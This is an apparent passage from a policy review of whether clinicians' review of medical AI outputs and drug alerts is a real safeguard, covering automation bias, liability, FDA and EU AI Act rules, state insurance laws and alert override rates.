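Much of this evidence comes from monitoring tasks that don't much resemble clinical work. In a typical vigilance experiment, the signal appears only briefly, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. Drug orders and draft notes also stay on the screen until the doctor moves on. Doctors tend to review drafts in short spells between other tasks, so Mackworth's half-hour limit has little bearing on them. Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency applies better to doctors, since it concerns people who handle several tasks at once, as most doctors do.

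The low-prevalence effect occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, but its size outside the laboratory is uncertain. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when lesions were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Caruso and colleagues noticed that smaller studies reported more extreme shifts, a sign that journals may have favored striking results. All of these experiments used images. Someone reading a draft note about a patient they saw ten minutes ago can compare it with what they remember, which a volunteer looking for a T among Ls cannot do.

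Caruso and colleagues also found a larger effect in experiments where participants learned after every image whether they had been right, and they think such experiments may overstate the effect in workplaces where feedback is scarce. In one study they discuss, both novices and experts became more reluctant to report cancerous blood cells when these were rare, but only if they received feedback. Clinicians seldom learn that a draft they approved was wrong, so their criterion may shift less than it does in the laboratory. This also complicates Baysari and colleagues' recommendation to tell prescribers what came of their responses to alerts, because when errors are rare, nearly all of that feedback would confirm that there had been nothing to find.

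## The view that institutions design review steps that cannot work

Vigilance research explains why clinicians miss errors in a stream of good drafts, but not why hospitals keep asking them to review the drafts. One explanation is that a review step helps the hospital and the software company even if it catches nothing, because it lets them put a product into use sooner with a clinician's name on the result. Critics who hold this view think replacing a tired doctor with a rested one would change little, since the rested one would have the same schedule and the same reasons to approve drafts without checking them.

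### Why alerts accumulate

A hypothetical hospital committee is deciding whether to keep an alert about a minor drug interaction. The alert fires 10,000 times a year and takes ten seconds to deal with, or about 28 hours a year. Spread over 500 clinicians, that is three minutes and 20 seconds each, so nobody complains. If the committee removes the alert and the interaction later injures somebody, the meeting record will show who voted for removal. A cautious member therefore votes to keep it, and votes the same way on the next hundred alerts like it. Each of those alerts takes only about 28 hours a year, but together they take about 2,800, more than one person's full-time job.

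The committee has little reason to weigh the harm an alert prevents against the interruption it causes, because its members could share the blame for the harm, while other people are the ones interrupted. The companies that sell interaction tables have a similar bias, since an injured patient may sue over a missing rule but nobody sues over an unnecessary one.

An alert also makes the doctor look more at fault if a drug combination harms a patient. Without the alert, the hospital's system would seem partly to blame. The alert leaves the hospital with a log showing that the software warned the doctor and the doctor went ahead, even if the doctor never read the warning.

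This argument is an inference from incentives, not a finding. It fits the Alabama hospital, which kept issuing allergy alerts that it could often have ruled out using its own records, but so does inertia. Rewriting a rule takes staff time, and a hospital that never got round to it would have just as many useless alerts as one that was afraid to remove them.

### How a signature moves the blame

In a 2024 policy, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, said the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" (Ashoo, 2026, *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*). The same policy acknowledged that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation. According to a legal column in *Physician's Weekly*, the principle also applies to AI scribes, so a doctor who issues a note under their own name is fully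 liable for it, just as if a human scribe had written it.

A contract can free a tool's developer from liability by leaving the final decision to doctors, although making doctors liable need not release anyone else. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. This is only one case, however, and Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

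Liability can also influence the decision itself. *Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the AI's reading, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they must document and justify the decision and reassure the patient, and they risk a lawsuit over a delayed cancer diagnosis if the AI was right. The doctor has paid attention and noticed what may well be an error, but still has good reasons to accept it.

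Liability can also push doctors to reject an AI's advice. According to HealthExec's *How to avoid malpractice suits stemming from AI utilization*, which reports a legal analysis in JAMA, doctors run a higher legal risk when they depart from standard care and the patient is harmed, whether they did so against the AI's advice or because of it. Fear of lawsuits should therefore lead doctors to rubber-stamp conventional or cautious suggestions, such as a biopsy, and to scrutinize unusual ones more closely.

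### Crumple zones and false reassurance

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people who operate automated systems to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When such a system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had limited control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident but had kept the reactor running. The Los Angeles Times headline was "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

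The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is a closer parallel to clinician review. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, as it was designed to, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. After that, only the pilot can be at fault. A company that sells AI as an aid to clinicians can similarly claim that its product worked correctly as long as a clinician had the chance to disagree.

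Elish does not think operators are blamed for every accident. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed. The technicians could not have seen the fault, and investigators had months to trace it before the public heard about it. UCSF's overdose is a mixed case, because the three clinicians who let it through were easy to blame, yet the hospital fired nobody. Elish also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall, so operators can be treated unfairly even in a system with a good safety record.

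In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 such policies. Green concluded that people are generally unable to provide the required oversight, and that the policies do harm by legitimizing flawed algorithms. An agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to fix or reject, and when someone objects, the agency and the vendor can point to the human in charge.

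The same could happen in a hospital. Managers would be unlikely to let a sepsis model that misses two thirds of cases decide alone who gets treated, but they might well buy it as an aid, assuming that clinicians will catch the cases it misses. If clinicians then become less watchful when the model gives no alert, patients are worse off than if the hospital had bought nothing. But the argument fails if reviewers catch a good share of the errors, because then requiring review makes the algorithm safer as well as easier to adopt. Evidence about officials who process benefit claims or court cases may not apply to doctors, who have trained for years to make the decision they are checking.

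### The medical versions

Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in the Lancet Viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, write that human oversight of medical AI works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". They give three reasons. First, AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale. Second, oversight that relies on a single, supposedly neutral reviewer misses harms to people who are disadvantaged in more than one way. Third, clinicians work under constraints that keep them from seriously questioning the AI's output.

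Even with unlimited time, a single reviewer could not detect some patterns of error. Suppose a model makes an extra error for one in ten patients from a group that makes up 2% of a practice. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day will meet such an error about once in 25 working days, too rarely to notice a pattern. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, discusses a real risk algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients because it used past healthcare spending as a measure of how ill people were. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, a disparity that a doctor could not have discovered by reading one patient's score.

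Toro-Tobon and colleagues object mainly to shifting responsibility from developers to doctors, who become the "final guarantors" of the AI's safety. They add that AI tools receive very different amounts of scrutiny before clinical use. Regulators treat diagnostic software in radiology as a medical device. Hospitals often build their own risk scores for emergency departments without any regulator's involvement, and the generative AI in primary care is often an unregulated general-purpose product. With these unregulated tools, the clinician may be the only check instead of the last of several.

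W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, focuses more on what clinicians can know. Price (2025) argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that regulators and hospitals leave much of the governance of AI to individual providers, who are poorly prepared for it. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, one of Price's examples is an algorithm for finding pneumonia on X-rays that performed well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others. It had learned to recognize features of the hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. Nobody could detect this flaw from one patient's X-ray. Doctors can't easily look up a product's weaknesses either, since fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial makeup of their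 data.

Price also argues that requiring an expert reviewer can defeat the purpose of the tool. An AI that does an ophthalmologist's work could help a clinic that has no ophthalmologist, but not if an ophthalmologist has to check every answer. Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly argue that in low-income and middle-income countries, where clinicians have very large patient loads, oversight that assumes somebody is always available is unrealistic and possibly dangerous.

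A legal and policy expert interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) compared relying on the physician to telling a soccer team, "Everybody off the field except the goalie."

### A day's reviewing, in minutes

Price said in an interview with the University of Michigan Law School that many clinicians don't have time to double-check. The time needed varies by clinic, but in a hypothetical eight-hour day, a primary care doctor has 480 minutes. Twenty visits of 20 minutes take 400, and phone calls, test results and a short break take another 40. That leaves 40 minutes to review the software's output.

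| Output | Number per day | Minutes for a real check | Minutes needed | Time available for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft visit notes | 20 | 3 | 60 | 51 seconds |
| Draft replies to patients | 30 | 2 | 60 | 34 seconds |
| Alerts and risk scores | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 9 seconds |
| Total | 90 | | 140 | |

The doctor needs 140 minutes and has 40. They can stay 100 minutes late, check two outputs in seven properly and approve the rest unchecked, or skim everything. Hospital policy states that a physician reviews every output, and the log will appear to confirm this because all 90 carry the doctor's approval. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review article, treats oversight as meaningful only if the clinician can inspect the underlying clinical information and has enough time and authority to reject the output. This doctor does not have enough time, so the review does not meet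 that standard.

To make time for real checks, the hospital would have to cut the 20 visits to 15, and would probably lose a quarter of the income. It bought the AI partly to save doctors time on writing, and could leave that time free for checking. If it books five more patients instead, its scheduling causes the shortage of time, and doctors can't fix that by being more conscientious.

The example assumes that a careful check takes minutes, but a doctor may need only seconds to see that a two-line reply about a refill is fine. More time also might not solve the problem. Abulibdeh and colleagues put only part of the blame on institutions, writing that automation bias "reflects cognitive as much as structural pressures". Reviewers who have enough time and can reject an output without penalty should catch many more errors than other reviewers if institutions are the main cause, but about as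 few if the main cause is attention.

### What the critics would do instead

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three changes. Clinicians would treat the AI as one voice in a discussion of the case. The communities that a system affects would share in governing it and could suspend it if it was harmful. Liability would move from clinicians to the organizations that design and deploy the tools. Only the change in liability acts directly on incentives, because the hospital that sets clinicians' schedules would have to pay for the harm those schedules cause. Discussing a case with an AI takes longer than approving its output, so the first proposal would worsen clinicians' shortage of time unless they used it for only a few difficult cases.

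Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. A hospital that followed the first step would have to test its reviewers as well as its software, for example by measuring how many known errors the reviewers catch.

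In the short term, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians a limited and clearly defined job. A hospital should state whether it expects a clinician to verify a result or to explain it kindly to the patient. In the long term, Price wants developers to test AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, so that it can run safely where there are few experts. Specialists would then audit random samples once the AI is in use.

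Auditing a sample of notes takes less time than reviewing every note. At three minutes each, 200 notes a month take ten hours. If 0.5% of notes contain a serious error, auditors will find one a month on average, and in about a third of months they will find none. If an update raises the error rate to 5%, they can expect to find ten, an increase that would be hard to miss. But an audit doesn't protect patients whose notes aren't sampled, so it can replace individual review only where the AI's usual error rate is acceptable without any check.

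Organizations with money at stake have proposals too, and most want someone else to take responsibility. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a brief from the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group. The AMA argued that doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the technology is outside their control. Later that month, the AMA called for laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended, and to make hospitals responsible for harmful errors by tools they require doctors to use. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems. The device makers' trade group wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

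### Someone to hold to account

A named clinician might be worth having even if they catch few errors. A doctor who can be sued over a tool has reason to refuse a bad one and to complain to the hospital about it. The AMA's campaign is some evidence of this, since the AMA also demands that AI companies carry insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Doctors with no liability would have less reason to press for these measures.

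Patients may also want a person to be accountable for what happened. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman argue in the Annals of Internal Medicine that AI cannot accept risk or take responsibility for the outcome, however accurate it becomes. In an international survey cited by *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients considered oversight by the endoscopist necessary. Most of the clinicians, administrators and developers interviewed in Britain for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* agreed that clinicians should ultimately bear responsibility. Elish also thinks it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because society cannot hold a machine accountable in the same way. But Elish objects that "human error"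 usually means the operator's error and rarely the designer's.

The critics can accept most of this and still ask which human should be accountable. Liability deters careless deployment only if it falls on someone who can prevent it, and a hospital doctor usually can't choose the software, see its training data or reduce the number of visits. Somebody also has to notice the error, and Price writes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that when medical AI errs, "it often goes unnoticed". Patients could hold a hospital executive to account as easily as a doctor, and the executive could withdraw the tool. The case for holding the named clinician accountable is much stronger in a small practice, where the doctor who signs the notes also picked the software and decides how many patients to see.

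## The view that clinician review is a real safeguard, and the laws that rely on it

Many doctors and lawmakers believe that clinicians catch errors when they review software's recommendations, which would strengthen the case for holding a named clinician accountable. Defenders of clinician review argue mainly that the clinician and the software have different information about the patient and so make different mistakes, though they don't deny that reviewers are busy or that their attention lapses. American and European law both depend on this argument, but they require surprisingly little proof that the review takes place.

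### What a clinician adds

The systematic review *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* describes a system that Yu and colleagues built to diagnose prostate cancer from MRI scans. A radiologist sees the system's assessment and can confirm, change or reject it using information about the patient that the algorithm doesn't have. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, an article about diabetes care, similarly argues that AI cannot currently replace doctors because of their situational awareness and experience.

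Such information can be worth a lot even when the software is poor. The original Epic sepsis alert was right 12% of the time at Michigan, which is odds of 0.12 to 0.88. Suppose the doctor goes to the bedside and notices something nobody has charted, such as new confusion, and that this sign is five times as common in patients with sepsis as in the others who set off the alert. (The figure is invented.) The doctor multiplies the odds by five:

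(0.12 / 0.88) × 5 = 0.68, or a probability of 41%

If the doctor instead finds a reassuring sign that is only a fifth as common in patients with sepsis as in patients without it, the probability drops to under 3%. The alert alone could not distinguish these two patients. A doctor who treats the first and overrides the alert for the second has used the alert well, though a researcher counting overrides would record the second case as a failure.

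On this view, clinician review is working as a safeguard when a prescriber justifiably overrides an alert. About 71,000 of the allergy alerts at the Alabama hospital concerned drugs that the patient had already received there. If the software had been able to cancel those orders without asking anyone, many patients would have gone without painkillers they could safely take. The prescribers who clicked past the alerts prevented this, even if some did so out of habit.

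The argument is weaker for approvals because, unlike rejections, they don't show that the doctor contributed anything. A doctor who approves 200 AI drafts in a row may have read all of them or none. Knowing the patient also helps only if the doctor thinks about the patient while looking at the draft.

Another argument for clinician review is that patients want someone to answer for a decision. One participant interviewed for *Cautious optimism*, a study of public attitudes to medical AI, wanted a human always in the loop in healthcare "to ensure accountability and contextual understanding". Others were less concerned, and one thought AI could make some individual decisions without oversight.

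*Balancing Innovation and Control*, an article on the EU's AI law, similarly proposes matching the amount of oversight to the potential harm, since checking every output is not always practical. For diagnosis, triage and treatment, it recommends that vetted clinicians verify the AI's answers for their colleagues, and calls this a safeguard against automation bias. The vetted clinicians can have the same bias, but a clinician whose only task is to verify the answer has fewer distractions than the doctor who asked for it. The hospital would have to pay for the verifying clinician's time, which is one reason to limit the arrangement to high-stakes decisions.

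### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set out what a reviewer needs in a 2026 comment in the journal npj Digital Medicine. According to Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, they argue that a clinician's involvement does not by itself amount to meaningful oversight. Human judgment protects patients only under four conditions:

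- knowledge of the system
- time to assess its outputs
- authority to challenge its recommendations
- practical ability to intervene

Three people could have stopped the UCSF overdose, but none did, because each met only some of the four conditions. The doctor could have cancelled the order with a click, but the alert gave her little idea of how large the overdose was. The pharmacist knew the drug well but was short of time. The nurse could have refused to hand over the pills, but she misunderstood what the barcode scanner checked, and because she was new to the hospital, she may not have felt able to use her authority to question the order.

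The comment recommends that hospitals build in the conditions at every stage, from buying an AI system to retiring it, rather than rely on individual vigilance. This position is close to that of the critics who blame institutions, and the disagreement is mostly about whether hospitals will ever provide what reviewers need. A hospital that took the conditions seriously would have to schedule time for review, which the doctor with 90 outputs and 40 spare minutes did not have.

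The four conditions do not include attention. A doctor who understands the AI scribe, has three minutes for each note and can freely reject a draft may still skim the fiftieth note because the previous 49 were fine. If the vigilance researchers are right, a hospital could meet every condition and still get rubber-stamping. But an inspector can check conditions such as the time allowed for review far more easily than whether a doctor was concentrating. This may be why lawmakers regulate the circumstances of review more than the review itself.

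### The American exemption for software a clinician can check

In the US, a company generally needs the FDA's clearance or approval before it can sell a medical device that carries more than low risk, and software can be a device. Congress exempted some clinical decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, lists four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

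1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, or with other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision, or makes recommendations to the professional, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

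The fourth criterion replaces the regulator's check with the clinician's. If a doctor can see why the software recommends a drug, Congress relies on the doctor to notice when the recommendation is wrong. The FDA lists drug interaction and allergy alerts as examples of exempt software if they meet this criterion. The agency therefore doesn't normally examine the kind of alert that prescribers in Alabama overrode 98.9% of the time.

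The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, how it works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in testing. The software should also point out gaps, such as a missing laboratory result. This information helps a reviewer, but the criterion covers only what the software enables, so the clinician does not have to read any of it. In 1980, McDonald and colleagues made references and reprints readily available to physicians, but the physicians acted on the computer's reminders without reading the articles.

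The FDA comes closest to asking for evidence of real review when it remarks that "in some cases" developers may need to test whether their design works for users. Such a test could show whether clinicians notice a bad recommendation in a quiet room, but it would reveal little about whether a doctor with 30 messages waiting would notice it. The guidance is also nonbinding, and a company that decides its software meets all four criteria for the exemption does not have to ask the FDA to confirm this. The agency can act against a company that wrongly claims the exemption, but it has no similar power over a doctor who approves everything, because it regulates products and leaves medical practice to the states.

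### How the FDA treats urgency and automation bias

The FDA's guidance warns of automation bias, in which clinicians may defer to software. To judge whether a clinician can really review a recommendation, the agency considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the same two factors in *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, its summary of the 2022 guidance.

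The FDA's 2022 guidance was stricter in some respects. Fulmer and Paulsen (2022) explained in an agency presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance*, that software failed the third criterion if it supported time-critical decisions or gave one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a list of options. The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026 and reissued it on January 29. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) describe the main changes. Urgency now counts under the fourth criterion, on the grounds that a hurried clinician has no time to review the basis of a recommendation. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

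The new leniency covers only software that fails the third criterion, so moving urgency to the fourth keeps urgent software under regulation. For example, the FDA will not enforce the device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device. According to Faruq and Deoras, software that raises an alarm for sepsis also remains regulated, because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports a time-critical decision.

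The leniency toward single recommendations could make rubber-stamping easier. A doctor shown a single antibiotic can accept it with a click, without having to choose from a list. But a list is no protection if the doctor always takes the top item, and the old rule gave developers a reason to pad lists with inferior options. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the FDA has not explained how it will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one.

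*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by Cooley, a law firm that advises software developers, objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA supports its concern with a single aerospace conference paper from 2004. That is thin support, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments gives much better evidence for the general claim that people over-rely on automation. The FDA's narrower claim that urgency makes over-reliance worse is plausible, but focusing on urgency leads the agency to overlook people who are short of time for other reasons. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA assumes that the clinician will have "sufficient time and training" because the task isn't urgent. Refill requests and visit notes aren't urgent either, but the doctor in the earlier example had 34 seconds for each message.

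None of this settles how the FDA will treat generative AI, which can draft a diagnosis. In a discussion paper issued on August 18, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI. Under the proposed framework, risk would depend on how independently the device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) broadly supports this approach. A device whose drafts need a clinician's approval would presumably count as less independent, and therefore less risky, even if clinicians approved every draft without reading it.

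The FDA is also considering whether some of these devices should have to show competence in their clinical tasks, according to PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026). That would take some of the burden off the reviewing clinician. Doctors' and hospitals' groups want to go further and are lobbying the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety, Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The agency plans to draft guidance over the coming year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

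### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk AI and makes human oversight one of the requirements, whereas the American exemption frees software from regulation because a clinician can check it. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The company must also enable them to stay aware of the risk of "automation bias", the term used in the article.

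Article 14 imposes these duties on the company that makes the system. Hospitals have their own duties under Article 26, which requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *The EU AI Act*, a paper on compliance for healthcare facilities, interprets this as requiring hospitals to name qualified staff for each high-risk system and give them the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off. The paper also recommends set procedures for overriding the system, to counter automation bias.

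Staying aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions do not prevent it. Inspectors can't observe awareness, so they would probably have to settle for a training record or a warning in the manual. The article contains one much tougher rule, but it doesn't apply to diagnoses. When an AI identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, nobody may act on the result until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

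Article 14 does not yet apply to medical AI. The EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules in July 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives August 2, 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, and December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed separately in Annex III, such as systems that triage emergency patients.

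Many systems will not have to meet the rules until later, if ever. A product on the market before its deadline generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. A hospital could therefore use a diagnostic tool from 2027 into the 2030s without Article 14 ever applying to it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes a separate deadline of August 2, 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may not be a medical device, in which case the high-risk rules would probably never cover it.

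Notified bodies, which are independent organizations that assess products before sale, are the first to check medical devices that fall under the rules. Team-NB, their association, expects them to examine the AI requirements in the ordinary device assessment. National authorities supervise products after that, and breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

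The arrangement could change again, because a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make medical device law the main framework for AI in devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The European Parliament is due to vote this month on simplifying that law, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). If the final law keeps that part of the Commission's proposal, Article 14 may no longer apply directly to medical devices.

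### State laws on insurance denials

American states have passed stricter rules for health insurers' coverage decisions. Insurers use software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary, and may refuse to pay if it isn't. California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Any AI the insurer uses must also take the individual patient into account rather than rely solely on data about groups.

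SB 1120 requires a human for denials but lets software approve requests alone, so it concentrates review where a mistake would deprive a patient of care. If an insurer receives 100,000 requests and its software recommends denying 10,000, reviewing those denials at five minutes each takes about 830 hours, compared with about 8,300 for reviewing every request. But the reviewers then see only cases the software has marked for denial, and their employer saves money when they agree. It is disputed whether insurers' reviewers did more than sign such denials before these laws.

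Other states use different wording, and some of it is tougher:

- Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment. The director may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.
- Texas's SB 815 (2025) forbids insurers' review agents to use an automated system to make a denial, even in part. The state's insurance commissioner may audit their use of such systems at any time.
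- Maryland and Nebraska passed laws in 2025 that resemble California's.

In California, the Department of Managed Health Care and the Department of Insurance enforce the law and can inspect an insurer's AI tools. The insurer must give reasons for a denial and tell the treating physician who was responsible for it. But reasons are easy to generate, and the law sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require a record of what the reviewer read. Independent medical review is a better test. Patients can take many denials to it, and outside doctors then decide the case again. If they kept overturning one insurer's denials, the state would have good reason to doubt that the insurer's reviewers were reading the files. Few patients appeal, though, and those who do may have unusually strong cases. These laws also don't cover the many workers whose employers fund their own health plans, because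 federal law largely prevents states from regulating such plans.

### The World Health Organization's guidance

The World Health Organization (WHO) cannot enforce its advice, but governments draw on it when they write rules. Its *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) lists six principles, the first of which is that humans should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. The WHO also recommends "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians help evaluate an AI during its development and use, with human supervision at certain points. In its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, the type of AI behind chatbots, the WHO warned that clinicians may overlook errors because of automation bias.

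Toro-Tobon and colleagues write in the BMJ that the WHO, the FDA and the EU all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The WHO's principle of human warranty is broader, because it also involves people who can evaluate a system across many patients. But the principle is meant for governments and developers, and it doesn't set a standard for proving that a particular reviewer examined a particular output.

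### Whether any rule would detect rubber-stamping

The binding rules each cover some of the four conditions. None guarantees the reviewer a minimum amount of time.

| Condition | FDA exemption | EU AI Act | California's SB 1120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Developer explains the method, data and test results | Reviewer can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Reviewer must know the clinical issue, not the software |
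| Time | Urgent tasks excluded, no minimum for others | Not mentioned, unless "support" covers it | Deadlines for a decision, no minimum |
| Authority | Software may not replace or direct the clinician's judgment | Hospital must give reviewers authority | Only a licensed professional can deny care |
| Ability to intervene | Not addressed | Reviewer can reverse the output or stop the system | Reviewer can approve the care |

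Even a reviewer who has everything in the table may approve outputs unread. Catching this would take evidence about the reviews themselves, such as the computer's record of how long each draft was open. At 250 words a minute, a 400-word note takes about a minute and a half to read, so a doctor who approves it after five seconds can't have read it. A longer time doesn't show that the doctor read the note, because they may have left it open while talking on the phone.

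The number of rejections is also informative if somebody knows how often the AI is wrong, for instance from the random audits that Price recommends. If a share e of drafts contain a serious error and a careful reviewer catches a share d of those, and never rejects a correct draft, the chance that this reviewer approves n drafts in a row is

(1 − e × d)^n

If 5% of drafts contain errors and a reviewer catches 80% of them, the chance that the reviewer approves 200 drafts in a row is 0.96^200, or about 0.03%. A doctor who has done so is very unlikely to be a careful reviewer. If only 0.5% of drafts contain errors, the chance is 45%, so 200 consecutive approvals are almost no evidence of careless review. The chance falls below 5% after about 750 consecutive approvals. A doctor who gets 30 draft replies a day receives that many in 25 working days, so a hospital could run this test on its own records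 even with a very good AI.

None of these rules requires a hospital or insurer to do so. The EU AI Act makes hospitals keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but it doesn't require the logs of medical AI to show how long reviewers looked or how often they disagreed with the system. A European authority could argue that a system isn't "effectively" overseen if its reviewers never reject anything, and inspectors in California or Texas could ask an insurer for its reviewers' times. These agencies may have enough power to detect rubber-stamping if they look for it.

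Until they do, it is most likely to come to light in a malpractice suit, where the patient's lawyers can demand the electronic record's log of who opened what and when. By then the patient has been harmed, and the log will show that the doctor spent five seconds on the note but not how many other notes were waiting.

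## Are dismissed alerts mistakes, and do patients gain when alerts are heeded?

A hospital's log can show that a doctor closed an alert after one second, but not whether closing it was a mistake or whether following its advice would have helped the patient. To identify mistakes, researchers have asked experts to review patients' charts, and the experts usually agree with the doctor. To measure the effect on patients' health, researchers have run trials in which doctors see the alert for some patients and not for others. In most of these trials, alerts changed care a little and made no measurable difference to patients' health. The main exception is a trial of an early warning system for hospital patients whose condition is getting worse.

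### How often clinicians override alerts

A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, depending on the study. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint covering 44 studies, found an average override rate of 79.8% for drug interaction alerts alone.

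The override rate depends heavily on which alerts a hospital chooses to show. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, where a committee had trimmed the list of drug interactions to reduce false alarms, primary care clinicians overrode 60% of the interruptive interaction alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports that doctors at two hospitals in Riyadh overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts. Inpatient orders there set off 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered. Four in five of all alerts were for duplicate drugs, and some of these were absurd. For example, a doctor who wanted to give 9 mg of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, which the software could flag as duplicates.

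The Riyadh doctors gave no reason for 38% of overrides, and about two thirds of the comments they typed were meaningless strings such as "Gjgfh". A doctor who types nonsense can still be right to continue with the order, even if it looks careless.

### How reviewers decide whether an override was right

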